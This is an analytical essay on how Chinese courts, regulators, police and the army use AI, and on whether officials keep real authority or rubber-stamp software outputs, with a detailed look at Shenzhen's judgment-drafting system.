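# Who decides when China governs with AI: courts, cities, censorship, policing and the army

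## The Party-state and the question of who decides

Government bodies in China use artificial intelligence (AI) in the courts, city management, censorship, policing and the armed forces. The Chinese Communist Party, which has governed the country since 1949, promotes these uses, and official rules say that AI should assist officials, not replace them. It is harder to establish whether officials make the final decision in practice. A judge may sign a judgment that software drafted, or a police officer may detain someone because a platform raised an alert, and in both cases a person formally made the decision.

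Some writers expect companies and elected governments to hand more and more decisions to AI, because customers and voters reward those that do. They argue that rulers who don't depend on customers or voters can refuse. China's leaders face no competitive elections and have adopted AI widely, so their record is a natural place to check this argument.

### How the Party directs the state

China is a Party-state, in which Communist Party bodies direct the government, the courts and the armed forces. The US Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) describes two interlocking hierarchies, one of the Party and one of the government, that run from Beijing down to small towns. The Party leader outranks the government leader at every level, so a provincial Party secretary ranks above the governor and a city's Party secretary above the mayor. The seven-member Politburo Standing Committee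 is at the top, led by Xi Jinping, the Party's General Secretary since 2012. Its members also hold the leading posts in the major parts of the political system.

The Party also works inside state institutions, through Party groups or committees in ministries and courts. The Congressional Research Service's *China's Political System in Charts* notes that these institutions must report to higher Party bodies. When a task involves several ministries, the Party sets up a "leading small group" or, for more important matters, a commission. Both put the heads of several departments under one senior leader. *Integrated fragmentation and the role of leading small groups in Chinese politics* (Tsai, 2026) explains that department heads comply because the group's leader usually outranks them and has a say in their promotion. In one case from 2009, a retired group leader objected to the promotion of an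 official who had ignored orders and skipped meetings. Other veterans interceded for the official, but the promotion still came a year late. Xi personally heads the commissions on reform, national security, finance and cyberspace.

Local officials look first to local superiors. The local Party committee, not the ministry in Beijing, typically chooses the head of a local state unit, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Power Vertical*; only a small group of agencies appoint their own people from above. When a ministry writes a rule about AI, local officials may therefore apply it with their city or county leaders' wishes in mind.

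Those officials are cadres, meaning the Party controls their appointment and promotion. *Reshaping the State* (Tsai 2026) describes the process in an anonymised "County S". When a post falls vacant, the county's organisation department, the Party's personnel office, nominates two or three candidates. To assess a nominee, inspectors ask 30 to 50 colleagues for ratings on unsigned forms. They also interview the nominee, check the personnel file and talk to the neighbours. Five county leaders then make the choice. Before 2012 this was often a formality. Since then the department has kept detailed minutes of who backed whom, so that higher authorities can punish the backers of an appointee who turns out badly.

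Cadres also face annual appraisals that give some goals more weight than others, and social stability is a "hard target". In the eastern city of Hangzhou, Tsai and two co-authors found that officials used the city's data for disease control and policing and tended to neglect services that mattered less for their careers. The city also counts how much data each of 101 departments and localities uploads, and the head of a unit that uploads too little can expect criticism from the mayor and a poorer chance of promotion. So a cadre may have good reason to supply data to a system without having any view on whether it works. Tsai adds that Party rules of this kind have never limited the supreme leader.

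### The court, the regulator and the military commission

The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, approves death sentences, hears appeals, issues interpretations of the law and guides the lower courts, according to the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *About the Supreme People's Court*. It also makes policy. Finder (2024) points out in *How China's Supreme People's Court Supports the Development of Foreign-Related Rule of Law* that the court's president is also its Party secretary, and that the members of its Party group must seek instructions from the Central Political-Legal Committee, the Party body that also oversees the police and the prosecutors.

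Lower-level judges work under similar constraints. *Smart courts, smart justice* (Papagianneas, 2024) describes courts that have both a legal and a political task, with the political one taking priority. They have little power to make institutions of equal or higher rank comply with the law, and they are short of money and staff. Scholars disagree about how much independent weight the law carries. Donald Clarke doubts that Chinese law and courts offer any meaningful resistance to political power, while Papagianneas thinks the law is an effective tool for citizens seeking their rights, though only at the Party-state's discretion. The dispute matters for AI because judges can lose authority to software only if they had it in the first place.

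The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online content, cybersecurity and personal data. It is a state regulator and also, under a second name, the office of the Party's cyberspace commission. According to The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023), the Party name gives it more political clout than an ordinary ministry has. Its treatment of the ride-hailing company DiDi shows how it can use that position. In July 2021 it opened a security review of DiDi two days after the company raised $4.4 billion in New York. About a year later it fined DiDi $1.2 billion and, citing national security, withheld the full decision. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022), which recounts the case, found that, unlike most administrative agencies, the regulator published neither its internal structure nor its budget.

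The Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed police and the militia. All three formally serve the Party, not the country. The commission had seven members when its current term began in 2022. Purges have since reduced it to Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin, whom the Party raised to the Politburo in October 2026 (ABC News, *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline*, 2026).

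### Formal and real authority

Delegation here means letting a system's output take effect unless a person steps in. It can happen without any change in the law. Suppose an official in a district office must approve every business licence. Software reads each application and drafts a decision, and the official, with 200 files to clear by evening, signs whatever it drafts. The official still has formal authority, the recognised right to decide, but real authority, the actual influence over what is decided, has passed to the software and to whoever set it up.

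The two terms come from economics. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, modelled a superior who may overrule a subordinate's proposals but must spend effort to learn enough to judge them. Let *E* be the probability that the superior becomes informed and *e* the probability that the subordinate does. An informed superior picks her own favourite option. An uninformed one accepts the subordinate's proposal, because choosing blindly would be worse. The subordinate therefore decides with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, and if neither knows enough, nothing is done. Before the cost of her own effort, the superior can expect

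*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*,

where *B* is the value to her of her favourite option and α, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of that value she can expect from the subordinate's favourite.

If the licensing official studies one file in ten and the software always produces a usable draft, then *E* is 0.1, *e* is 1, and the software's draft determines the outcome in 90% of cases. The official's loss depends on α. If α is 0.95, she gets 95.5% of the value she would get by choosing well every time, and if it is 0.5, she gets 55%. Aghion and Tirole were modelling people, who have careers and preferences of their own. Software has neither, but the agency that chose its rules has both, and the drafts may suit that agency better than they suit the official who signs them.

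The model also helps predict where rubber-stamping will occur. Superiors lose real authority when they have too much to supervise or must decide in a hurry, and both conditions are common in China's overworked courts and in county offices that have taken on duties without adding staff. A military commission of two people may face the same difficulty. Aghion and Tirole use "delegation" only for arrangements in which the superior cannot overrule the subordinate. Few of the Chinese systems would meet that definition, and a looser one is needed to include officials who could refuse to sign but never do.

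Real authority can also shift to the people who prepare documents, with no computer involved. In the leading groups that Tsai studied, the lead department drafts the documents that set a meeting's agenda, and the group's office writes most of the reports that its leader reads out. The office has to reflect the leader's views, which limits what it can add of its own.

Four questions separate the arrangements that the phrase "AI-assisted" can cover:

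1. Who sets the system's rules, including its thresholds and the data it draws on?
2. Whose action takes effect by default, if nobody does anything further?
3. Who can override the system, that is, change or cancel what it proposed or did, and how often do they?
4. Who answers for the result when it is wrong?

For the licensing office, the answer to the first question might be a provincial agency, and the answer to the other three might be the official, who almost never overrides the software. On paper, a person is in charge at nearly every point. The low override rate suggests that the software decides in practice, but the rate would also be low if the drafts were good and the official read every one. To tell the two apart, one would need to know how long officials spend on a file, whether they catch planted or known errors, and what happens to those who disagree with the software.

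"Human control" can also mean either control by the top leadership or control by the official handling the case. The University of Oxford's *China* (2025), a survey of AI in Chinese criminal justice, describes a platform at the High People's Court of Jiangsu, a province north of Shanghai. The platform predicts the sentence in a criminal case, compares it with the sentence the judge gave, and issues a warning if the gap exceeds a fixed threshold. The judge still passes sentence but has a reason to stay near the prediction to avoid a warning, which gives the court that runs the platform a new way to influence sentencing. Saying that "humans remain in control" here would be true but not very informative, because some control has probably shifted from the judge to more senior people.

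### Three readings of the record

One reading is that China is quickly delegating decisions to AI. Evidence for this would include AI outputs that take effect without approval, approvals so routine that they change nothing, penalties for officials who override the AI, and more such arrangements each year. The policing platform in Xinjiang, a region in the far west, is a possible example. The Oxford survey reports that the platform flags people as suspicious for things like using a virtual private network or carrying an unusual amount of fuel, and that police use its alerts as grounds for detention. An officer still has to act on the alert, so whether the platform is in effect making the decision depends largely on how often officers look into a case and let the person go.

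Others think humans are keeping their authority. Evidence for this view would include officials often overriding AI systems without penalty, agencies restricting or withdrawing systems after complaints, and officials answering personally for mistakes. Sentencing software in several Chinese cities shows judges the average sentence in similar past cases, which they may disregard. This is good evidence that judges have formal authority, but weak evidence that they have real authority until someone records how often they depart from the average and why.

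Another possibility is that officials do delegate decisions to software, but only in surveillance and enforcement, where the people affected have little means of objecting, and keep control of decisions about money, appointments and policy. Evidence for this would be that software increasingly makes the default decision in policing or censorship but not in ordinary administration. The priorities of Hangzhou's officials fit the pattern, although officials can use data more for policing and still make the decisions themselves. Systems that grant permits or benefits without an official's approval would be evidence against it. The contrast may also partly reflect where outsiders have looked, since foreign attention has focused heavily on surveillance.

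### What the evidence can bear

Most available figures come from the agencies that run the systems. A police deputy captain in Kunshan, a city in Jiangsu, credited AI with helping to resolve 609 telecoms fraud cases and with raising efficiency more than fivefold. The Oxford survey reports a 70% cut in the time that courts in Hainan, an island province, take to produce written judgments. These figures may be accurate, but they measure speed and output, which would also improve if officials stopped reading the drafts.

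Procurement notices, in which agencies invite bids for software, are less promotional and often specific. They show what an agency wanted to buy, which may differ from what the supplier delivered or what staff used. Leaked files can show how a system works, but usually for one place and period, and it is hard to know how typical that place was. Yu (2026) observes in *China's Approach to AI* that much outside analysis relies on close reading of policy documents. Those documents mostly set out what is supposed to happen.

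Independent fieldwork is scarce and depends on luck. Organisation departments generally refuse interviews with scholars, but Tsai's team got into County S because one author's university friend had become head of the department there. They made four visits between 2018 and 2020 and interviewed 20 people. Tech Policy Press' *New Book Challenges Assumptions on Digital Governance in China* mentions another difficulty, which is that the limits on what researchers may ask shift over time.

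The gaps are widest on who is held responsible for mistakes. The Supreme People's Court held in 2018 that information produced by Party organisations generally falls outside the rules on government disclosure. Chinese courts publish judgments in a national online database, but Papagianneas notes that they leave out cases of judicial corruption and criminal decisions about misconduct by judges. If a court punished a judge for wrongly following or ignoring software, outsiders might well never hear of it.

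## What the Party requires of AI

China's leaders demand political loyalty from AI, meaning that its output must not challenge the Party, and they also demand that a person make the decision. A system can meet either demand without meeting the other. A censorship filter that deletes posts automatically may fully meet the first demand even though no person decides on any deletion. An official who checks every line that a foreign chatbot drafts for her makes the decision herself, but the chatbot has not passed a political test.

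The loyalty rules bind companies and include numerical tests. The demand that humans make decisions comes mostly from speeches and guidance, which are vaguer about what anyone must do.

### Loyalty

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect that August. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. They must also prevent their systems from producing content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system.

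The measures rank below a statute, but they bind any company that offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China. They exempt organisations that build or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a drafting tool available only to a court's judges would probably be exempt. They do not require a person to approve what a system produces.

Public-facing services must also pass a government security review and register before launch (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). GB/T 45654-2025, a national standard in force since November 2025, sets out how to test them. The "T" marks it as recommended, so ignoring it is not in itself an offence. But a company has to convince the regulator that its service is safe, and following the standard is the obvious way to do that.

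The first tests concern training data. A company may not use a source, such as a website, if more than 5% of its content is unlawful or otherwise harmful by official criteria. Staff must then read a random sample of at least 4,000 items from the training data as a whole, and at least 96% must pass.

That sample is large enough to be a fairly strict check. If 5% of the data were offending, a sample of 4,000 would contain about 200 offending items on average, with a standard deviation of about 14, and the chance of finding 160 or fewer would be roughly one in 500. But data with 3% offending material would almost always pass, and 3% of a modern training set is a huge amount of text. A company can therefore meet the standard with a model trained on plenty of material the Party dislikes, which makes testing the model's output important.

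To test its model, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 categories of risk. Eight categories cover violations of core socialist values, including subversion, separatism and damage to the country's image. The rest include discrimination, commercial misconduct and breaches of privacy. The company draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. If the questions were spread evenly, each category would supply about 32 of them, so a model could fail every question in three categories and still pass. A separate test of questions that the model should refuse makes this less likely for the most sensitive subjects.

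All of these tests measure the content of an answer, so the result is the same whether an official reads the answer before acting on it or a computer acts on it automatically.

### Human decision

Xi has used the formula "safe, reliable and controllable" for AI since at least 2018, before chatbots were in general use. He returned to the subject at a Politburo study session in April 2025, where he also told officials to "prioritize application-oriented development", according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). "Controllable" doesn't specify who controls the AI or at what point, so either an emergency switch in Beijing or a clerk who reads every file would satisfy it.

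Xi was more explicit on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said AI must remain "always under human control" and should be a tool that people can trust. Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), a commentary on the speech, reports that he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response. People's Daily's *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (2026) quotes him as also asking how to ensure safety "when algorithms take part in decision-making". In asking this, he took it for granted that algorithms will take part. Officials could adopt all four measures without requiring a person to approve individual decisions.

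A speech by Xi creates no legal duty, although a cadre would be unwise to ignore it. Ministries and local governments have to turn it into rules, and they have wide discretion over how.

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published on 15 September 2025, goes into more detail. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, produced it under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the first version, from 2024, as a "declaration" and the second as an "instruction manual", with more than 30 measures covering AI systems from development to use. The framework calls for people to keep ultimate control of AI and lists ways to do so, including kill switches, the ability to restore an earlier version of a model, and logs of what a system did.

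These measures let people stop a system or trace its mistakes. But even with a kill switch and complete logs in her office, the licensing official who has 200 files to clear by evening could still sign every draft unread. The framework is also a technical document with no legal force.

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" opinions on spreading the use of AI in August 2025. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, lists the six areas they cover: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. Governance includes government services, city management, public safety and law enforcement. The opinions set goals of more than 70% take-up of AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but no such goal for human review.

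Opinions of this kind are instructions to ministries and local governments, and a citizen could hardly sue over them. They do influence officials, because cadres' appraisals already favour goals that a superior can count, and a target like "70% by 2027" is easier to measure than how carefully someone reads.

The documents that most clearly require a person to decide apply to particular institutions. The Supreme People's Court's 2022 opinions require this of judges, and October 2025 guidelines on large language models in government require it of officials. The guidelines call this "supportive positioning", meaning that AI assists staff and does not replace them.

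### Chen Yixin's article

On 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published a long article on AI in *China Cyberspace*, the Cyberspace Administration's magazine. His ministry runs foreign intelligence and the secret police. *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, called the article one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the dangers of AI.

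In Cowhig's translation, Chen begins by calling AI a strategic industry and the main arena of global technological competition, and describing innovation as the "primary driving force" and security as the "baseline requirement". He then lists six risks, which JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reprints in full.

The first is the threat to Party rule. Chen notes that AI products in China had more than 500 million users by June 2026. He writes that "hostile forces" use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk, and to stir up antagonism. He calls this public-opinion and cognitive warfare, and says it directly threatens China's "political security, institutional security and ideological security".

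Four of the others also concern rivals and enemies. AI makes it easier to find and exploit flaws in software, and Chen names two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of this. Martin notes that Chen did not claim anyone had used either model against China. Foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect secrets, while careless Chinese users enter sensitive data into foreign products. Countries with a lead in AI restrict technology exports and build closed systems. Chen writes that AI is moving from a supporting role in war to a key one, and cites the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

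The remaining risk, fifth on Chen's list, can arise without an enemy. Opaque algorithms and corrupted data can worsen existing prejudice, misuse of personal data can erode users' trust, and automatic decisions make it hard to establish who is responsible. Chen adds that law and ethical rules keep falling behind. This is the closest he comes to the question of who decides, but he objects to the difficulty of assigning blame and does not call for people to take the decisions back.

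So Chen worries mainly about what hostile people do with AI. None of his six risks is a system that acts against the wishes of the people running it. Even when he discusses open-source agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer, he worries that outsiders could seize control of the machine or that data could leak. His article appeared a day after Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that AI was advancing faster than its safeguards. Bloomberg found that the article did not mention calls by American companies to slow down.

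Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, reads the article as evidence that the Party worries most about keeping political control. Chen's order of priorities fits that reading, but it could also reflect his job. A state security minister is responsible for looking for hostile forces, and the head of another ministry might have written a different list.

His proposals fit the diagnosis. According to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), he wants:

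- closer coordination between government departments and stronger security reviews;
- a supervision platform that monitors AI risks and gives early warnings;
- more research into where AI is heading and into the chips and software beneath it;
- specific laws on developing, using and overseeing AI.

He also calls for open international rules and opposes "technological barriers", by which he mainly means foreign controls on what China can buy. China Daily's account includes no proposal that officials approve AI systems' decisions. A supervision platform would help central agencies see how AI is being used, but would do little to change how much county officials rely on AI.

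### Laws and guidance up to December 2026

By early December 2026 China still had no general AI law. The main statutory change was an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026. Zou (2026), in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*, explains that a new Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure while improving ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision. According to Zou, it turns principles from earlier regulations, including the 2023 measures, into statute. The amendment also raised the maximum fine for network operators whose security failures cause especially grave damage to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), with up to 1 million yuan for the individuals directly responsible. These fines apply to breaches of network security duties, so an agency doesn't incur one merely by letting software make decisions.

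On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued opinions on AI disputes that address liability. Under these opinions, courts should generally base liability on fault, considering how the system was used, how autonomous it was and how transparent it was. For instance, a company whose chatbot defames someone is liable if it fails to act after the victim complains. Zou, who teaches law in Beijing, expects courts will need several cases to work out what "degree of autonomy" means. The opinions cover private claims and do not settle how an official is held accountable for a decision that software drafted.

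TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) followed a week later. It adds an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents and keeps "preventing loss of control" among its five principles. In the preface, the drafters write that AI is beginning to speed up its own improvement, and they call for vigilance about whether its pace and direction might exceed what people can foresee and control. Chen's list from the day before includes no similar fear about AI itself.

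The new version doesn't bind anyone directly either. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, told state television that regulators could still use it to assess companies, in an interview reprinted in Huaqiao Net's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). The 2025 standard on generative AI seems to work similarly, except that it sets pass marks and companies meet it as they go through a compulsory registration.

The latest statement is *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, an essay in the *People's Daily* of 1 December 2026 by Zhang Hongshi, who heads a provincial social science academy and its Party group. Zhang (2026) calls for close monitoring, audit trails and a human "backstop" for high-risk systems, and for clearer rules on legal responsibility. The essay is advice, even though it appeared in the Party's main newspaper. Zhang's call for a human backstop also suggests that the matter was not yet settled as of December.

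### Fear of losing control, or permission to adopt

Some of this looks like real alarm. The standards committee has revised its framework every year, and each version gives more space to AI that acts on its own. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that American researchers warn about. Xi raised human control in front of foreign governments at an international conference, although such statements are easy to make and make China look responsible.

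There is at least as much evidence that the texts encourage adoption. Framework 3.0 calls innovation the "first priority" in the same sentence that makes preventing risk its starting point. Xinhua's commentary said that Xi's words were not meant to shackle AI. In CCTV News' *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun, of a research academy that helped to draft the new framework, praised regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under supervision, for giving innovators room to make mistakes. In the same broadcast, an official from the Cyberspace Administration's data centre admitted that regular professional testing of safety guardrails was still missing. Beijing Review's *Reining in AI Power* (2026), a commentary in a state magazine, discusses how people can hand machines part of their decision-making power and still trust the outcome. It calls for safeguards but assumes that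 people will hand over that power.

The burdens leaders are willing to impose are probably better evidence of their priorities than what they write. To keep content loyal, they require a chatbot company to filter its data, build question banks and wait for registration before it can sell anything to the public. A government office faces no comparable check before using software that in practice makes its decisions. On this evidence, the fear of hostile or disloyal content is strong and long-standing. The fear of AI escaping control appears sincere among the people who draft technical guidance, but it has not yet produced a general rule that slows officials down.

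The comparison is a little unfair to the rules on human decision-making. Content rules grew out of decades of internet censorship, and scoring a thousand chatbot answers is easier than telling whether an official has thought about a file. The government also needs public rules for companies but can direct its own offices through internal orders that outsiders never see, so a missing law is weaker evidence about courts and ministries than it would be about chatbots. Geopolitechs also reports that the Cyberspace Administration has been in no hurry to issue new binding law since its generative AI rules, so the lack of a law on human decision-making may partly reflect general caution.

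## Courts: judges who draft with AI

Before large language models reached China's courts, judges already had a written rule on who decides cases. Under article 5 of the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, issued on 8 December 2022, AI may never decide a case in a judge's place, however far the technology advances. A judge may decline to use AI or stop using it partway through, and whoever makes the judgment remains responsible for it.

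The opinions' wording on technology rules out letting AI decide cases, however good it becomes. But under the same opinions, courts are to extend AI to every type of case, use it to generate and check legal documents, and provide "whole-process high-level" support by 2030. The opinions contain no penalty for a judge who signs an AI draft without reading it.

Zhang Jun, the court's president, repeated the rule in his work report to the national legislature on 9 March 2026. He said that courts must develop AI steadily and prudently and limit it to an assisting role, and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) called this a red line.

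Four years after article 5, the Supreme People's Court was still working out what the article requires in daily practice. In November 2026 Zhang chaired two meetings on a draft set of opinions on AI-assisted adjudication. According to the court's account, participants agreed that judges must lead and that courts must never pursue efficiency alone. One official suggested putting the prohibitions in a separate chapter, and another participant wanted wording that left room for future uses.

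### One civil case in Shenzhen

The most developed system is in Shenzhen, a technology centre of about 18 million people on the border with Hong Kong. Its intermediate court, which supervises the city's district courts, launched the system for all civil and commercial cases on 28 June 2024 and later extended it to administrative and criminal cases. The developers divided a judge's work into five stages and 85 procedures. Forty judges helped design the system and more than 300 helped test it, according to a white paper that Southern Metropolis Daily (2026) summarised in *从辅助办案到数智原生*.

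Suppose a lender sues over an unpaid loan. When the complaint arrives, the system checks it against the requirements for registering a case, and a judge confirms the result. If the court accepts the case, the system extracts the parties, dates, sums of money and evidence from the electronic file and builds an index. The judge checks, corrects and adds to this summary. According to the white paper, reading a file could once take a whole day and now sometimes takes less than an hour.

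Before the hearing, the system lists the points in dispute, drafts an outline of the hearing and finds the relevant law. During the hearing, it records both sides and analyses their statements as they speak. Fu Luqi, a senior judge, described a loan case in which the software flagged inconsistencies in the agreements and interest rates. She questioned the parties about them and resolved a long-running dispute in one hearing, according to Newsgd's *China's local judicial systems embrace AI to improve efficiency*.

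After the hearing, the judge decides what happened, which law applies and who wins. The system drafts the judgment only after that, based on the judge's result. It also flags doubtful matters for the judge to rule on, according to the Hong Kong legislature's fact sheet on Shenzhen (2025). The draft follows the Supreme People's Court's template. Newsgd reports that preparing a document takes under five minutes, down from an hour. The judge then revises and signs the draft, and the system logs its own analysis and the judge's decisions. The court does not allow the software to produce a conclusion at one click.

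Shenzhen has not delegated the outcome of cases to AI, because no judgment takes effect until a judge signs it. But any sentence of the AI's draft that the judge leaves unchanged becomes part of the judgment.

Judges are more likely to cede real authority to software when it summarizes the evidence for them. If the borrower had repaid half the loan, but the software's summary left out the proof, which was in a long bank statement, a judge who read only the summary could decide independently and in good faith and still be wrong. The model would then write a fluent justification for the wrong result she gave it. Caixin reports that Li Bin, a Beijing lawyer, wants judges to go through the details of a case themselves for this sort of reason.

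In copyright disputes over fabric patterns, a court in Keqiao, a textile district in the eastern province of Zhejiang, relies on software for part of the evidence. The software compares the disputed design with more than 103,000 registered works to help establish who owns it and whether it is original. The judge still rules on the claim but could hardly repeat that search by hand.

### Does the judge really decide first?

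Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models*, examined the Shenzhen court as a case study, drew on research in behavioural science, and ran an experiment with real judges. They call the court's use of a language model to write judicial opinions arguably the first systematic use of its kind anywhere. They found a regular sequence:

1. The judge makes an initial decision.
2. The model writes reasoning to support it.
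3. The judge revises the reasoning and issues the final judgment.

In this sequence, Liu and Li mainly worry that the model will too readily write what the judge wants, rather than that the judge will defer to the model. Writing out reasons is a check on a decision, because a judge who cannot find a convincing argument for the lender may begin to wonder whether the borrower should win. A model can supply that argument in minutes and so reinforce what the judge already believed. "It's pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want," Liu told the University of Hong Kong's magazine, HKU Bulletin, in *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025). The experiment gave mixed evidence, so this effect is plausible but not established.

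Liu and Li also claim that the sequence will remain stable however the technology changes, because accountability rests with judges, not machines. Some evidence supports this. After three major redesigns of the system by September 2026, the white paper still required the judge to settle the facts, the law and the result before the software drafted anything.

But accountability determines who signs a judgment, and a judge can be fully accountable for an outcome that software showed her before she had decided. Shenzhen's designers chose the order of the steps, and a software update could reverse it by showing the likely result alongside the summary of the file. Criminal courts elsewhere already have systems that propose a sentence before the judge passes one. The participant who wanted the new opinions to leave room for future uses evidently didn't regard the present limits as permanent.

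The sequence also leaves out what the software does before the judge decides. By the time a Shenzhen judge makes her "initial" decision, it may have summarised the file, listed the disputed issues and outlined the questions for the hearing. For particular types of dispute, its newer agents also perform legal calculations and what the white paper calls in-depth analysis. So although the judge decides before the model writes the reasons, the model may already have influenced what she knows about the case.

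The formal order will probably last in courts that build it into their software, at least while article 5 stands. It is much less certain that judges will keep forming their own view first. A busy judge gains little by doing so if the AI's summary is usually right, and it will be right more often as models improve.

Leng's *AI technologies integrate into Chinese people's daily lives at an accelerating pace* (2025), a report in the state-run Global Times, describes a judge in Hangzhou who studies a platform's analysis, holds an online hearing and reaches a verdict 20 minutes later. A model drafts the judgment, which the judge reviews and signs. This follows Liu and Li's sequence exactly. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the verdict came from the analysis.

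### Two hours and forty minutes per case

Shenzhen's judges closed an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024 and 261 more than the average in Guangdong, the surrounding province, according to Zheng in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*. Zheng says courts in dozens more cities will introduce the AI system. By September 2026, the Supreme People's Court had built the system's functions into the national case-handling platform and was testing them in 23 courts across 11 provinces, according to 百姓关注 in *深圳建成全球首个AI辅助审判系统* (2026).

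If a judge works 2,000 hours a year, the average time available per case has changed as follows:

- 2024: 2,000 ÷ 495 ≈ 4.0 hours
- 2025: 2,000 ÷ 744 ≈ 2.7 hours

The difference is about 80 minutes. Cutting the drafting of one document from an hour to five minutes would save 55 minutes, and faster reading could easily save the rest. So the software could account for the whole increase without judges thinking any less about each case. But these figures are averages over very different cases, and assistants share the work, so they don't show how long anyone spent on a particular case.

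AI does not deserve credit for the whole increase. The white paper partly credits changes in how courts manage cases, specialised handling of some disputes and efforts to motivate staff. Courts across China, most of which did not have Shenzhen's system, also closed 8.9% more cases in 2025 than in 2024.

The starting figure is uncertain too. Newsgd reported in the system's first year that 1,173 judges handled over 700,000 cases annually, or nearly 600 each, but the court's later figures imply 495 each for 2024. Measured from 600, the rise to 744 per judge in 2025 is about 24%, half of what the court reports. The court closed 773,828 cases in 2025, which at 744 each means about 1,040 judges. That is over a tenth fewer than Newsgd reported, so either the city lost judges or the two sources counted them differently.

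The way courts count cases also changed. Until 2025, courts usually tried mediation before registering a case. Since then they have registered the case first and mediated afterwards, so a dispute settled by mediators can now count as a registered case. According to an annex to Zhang's report, the national totals leave out cases settled this way to keep the two years comparable. If Shenzhen's courts did not make the same correction, part of their increase comes from the change in counting.

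The court also cites signs of better quality. The white paper reports that the rate of appeals fell by 48%, and the rate at which higher courts changed judgments or sent them back fell by 65%. This is some evidence that judges are not signing careless drafts. But most appeals from Shenzhen's district courts go to the intermediate court, which built and uses the system. If both courts work from similar summaries, an error in a summary could survive the appeal.

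Researchers could try to separate these causes by comparing the 23 courts in the trial with similar courts that had not yet received the software. They could count cases the same way in both groups and have independent judges grade a sample of the judgments.

### The national model

The Supreme People's Court unveiled its own language model, Faxin, in November 2024. Sprick, in *AI for China's Courts*, describes four sources of training data:

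- China Judgements Online, the public database, which holds almost 160 million decisions;
- a smaller collection of cases that the court has selected and edited since 2024;
- a reference library of laws, official documents, cases and academic writing;
- an internal service where court staff ask questions about the law and receive official answers.

The court's publishing house managed the project, and a laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing built the model with Modelbest, a company that Tsinghua founded. Modelbest's investors include the technology company Huawei and the city governments of Beijing and Shenzhen. Faxin is marketed as having a "correct political orientation", in line with the loyalty that regulators demand of public chatbots.

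Choosing the data gives the top court a new kind of influence over lower courts. Judges can see which cases the court has selected when they search for precedents, but they may not realise that the wording of a draft they accept derives from those cases. Zhang regards uniform application of the law as one of the chief benefits of the court's databases, and people judged differently for the same conduct in different cities have reason to want it. But a mistaken official answer could spread to thousands of judgments before anyone appealed.

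Training on past judgments can also preserve their faults. *LLMS on TRIAL* (Hu et al., 2026) tested how fairly language models judge cases and found inconsistency and bias, particularly related to the demographic details of the people involved. Models that predicted outcomes more accurately were more biased. Neither a model's size nor its release date made a significant difference, so a court can't assume that a newer model will be fairer.

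Sprick found no information about how the court tested Faxin. On LawBench, a Chinese test of legal AI, other models predicted criminal sentences very well but did much worse when they had to cite the right article of a law or apply it accurately. Shenzhen tries to limit such mistakes by connecting its system to a legal database, so that judges can trace a citation to its source. A judge who checks will catch an invented article fairly easily, but will find it harder to notice that a real article does not fit the facts.

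National figures probably overstate how much Chinese courts use AI. Sprick cites a 2023 report on court technology in which 97% of Chinese courts used software that automatically finds similar cases, 98% used generative AI and 91% used sentencing tools. The 98% probably includes older software that fills in templates. It cannot refer to language models writing judgments if Liu and Li are right that Shenzhen was arguably the first court to use them systematically. All three figures also count courts, so a court with one user would count the same as a court where everybody used the tool.

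According to Chen's *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, the Supreme People's Court said that AI had a role in every verdict, but a role might mean no more than retrieving a similar case that the judge ignored.

### AI advice to prosecutors

Shanghai's high court and iFlytek, a Chinese AI company, developed the 206 System, which prosecutors and judges use in criminal cases. According to the University of Oxford survey, the courts, prosecutors and police assigned more than 400 officials to advise about 300 iFlytek employees on legal standards. The first aim was to prevent wrongful convictions by checking that every required piece of evidence was in the file. A Shanghai police officer claimed in 2019 that the software made it impossible for police to fabricate or omit evidence. This is hard to believe, since checking that a confession is in the file doesn't establish that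 it is true.

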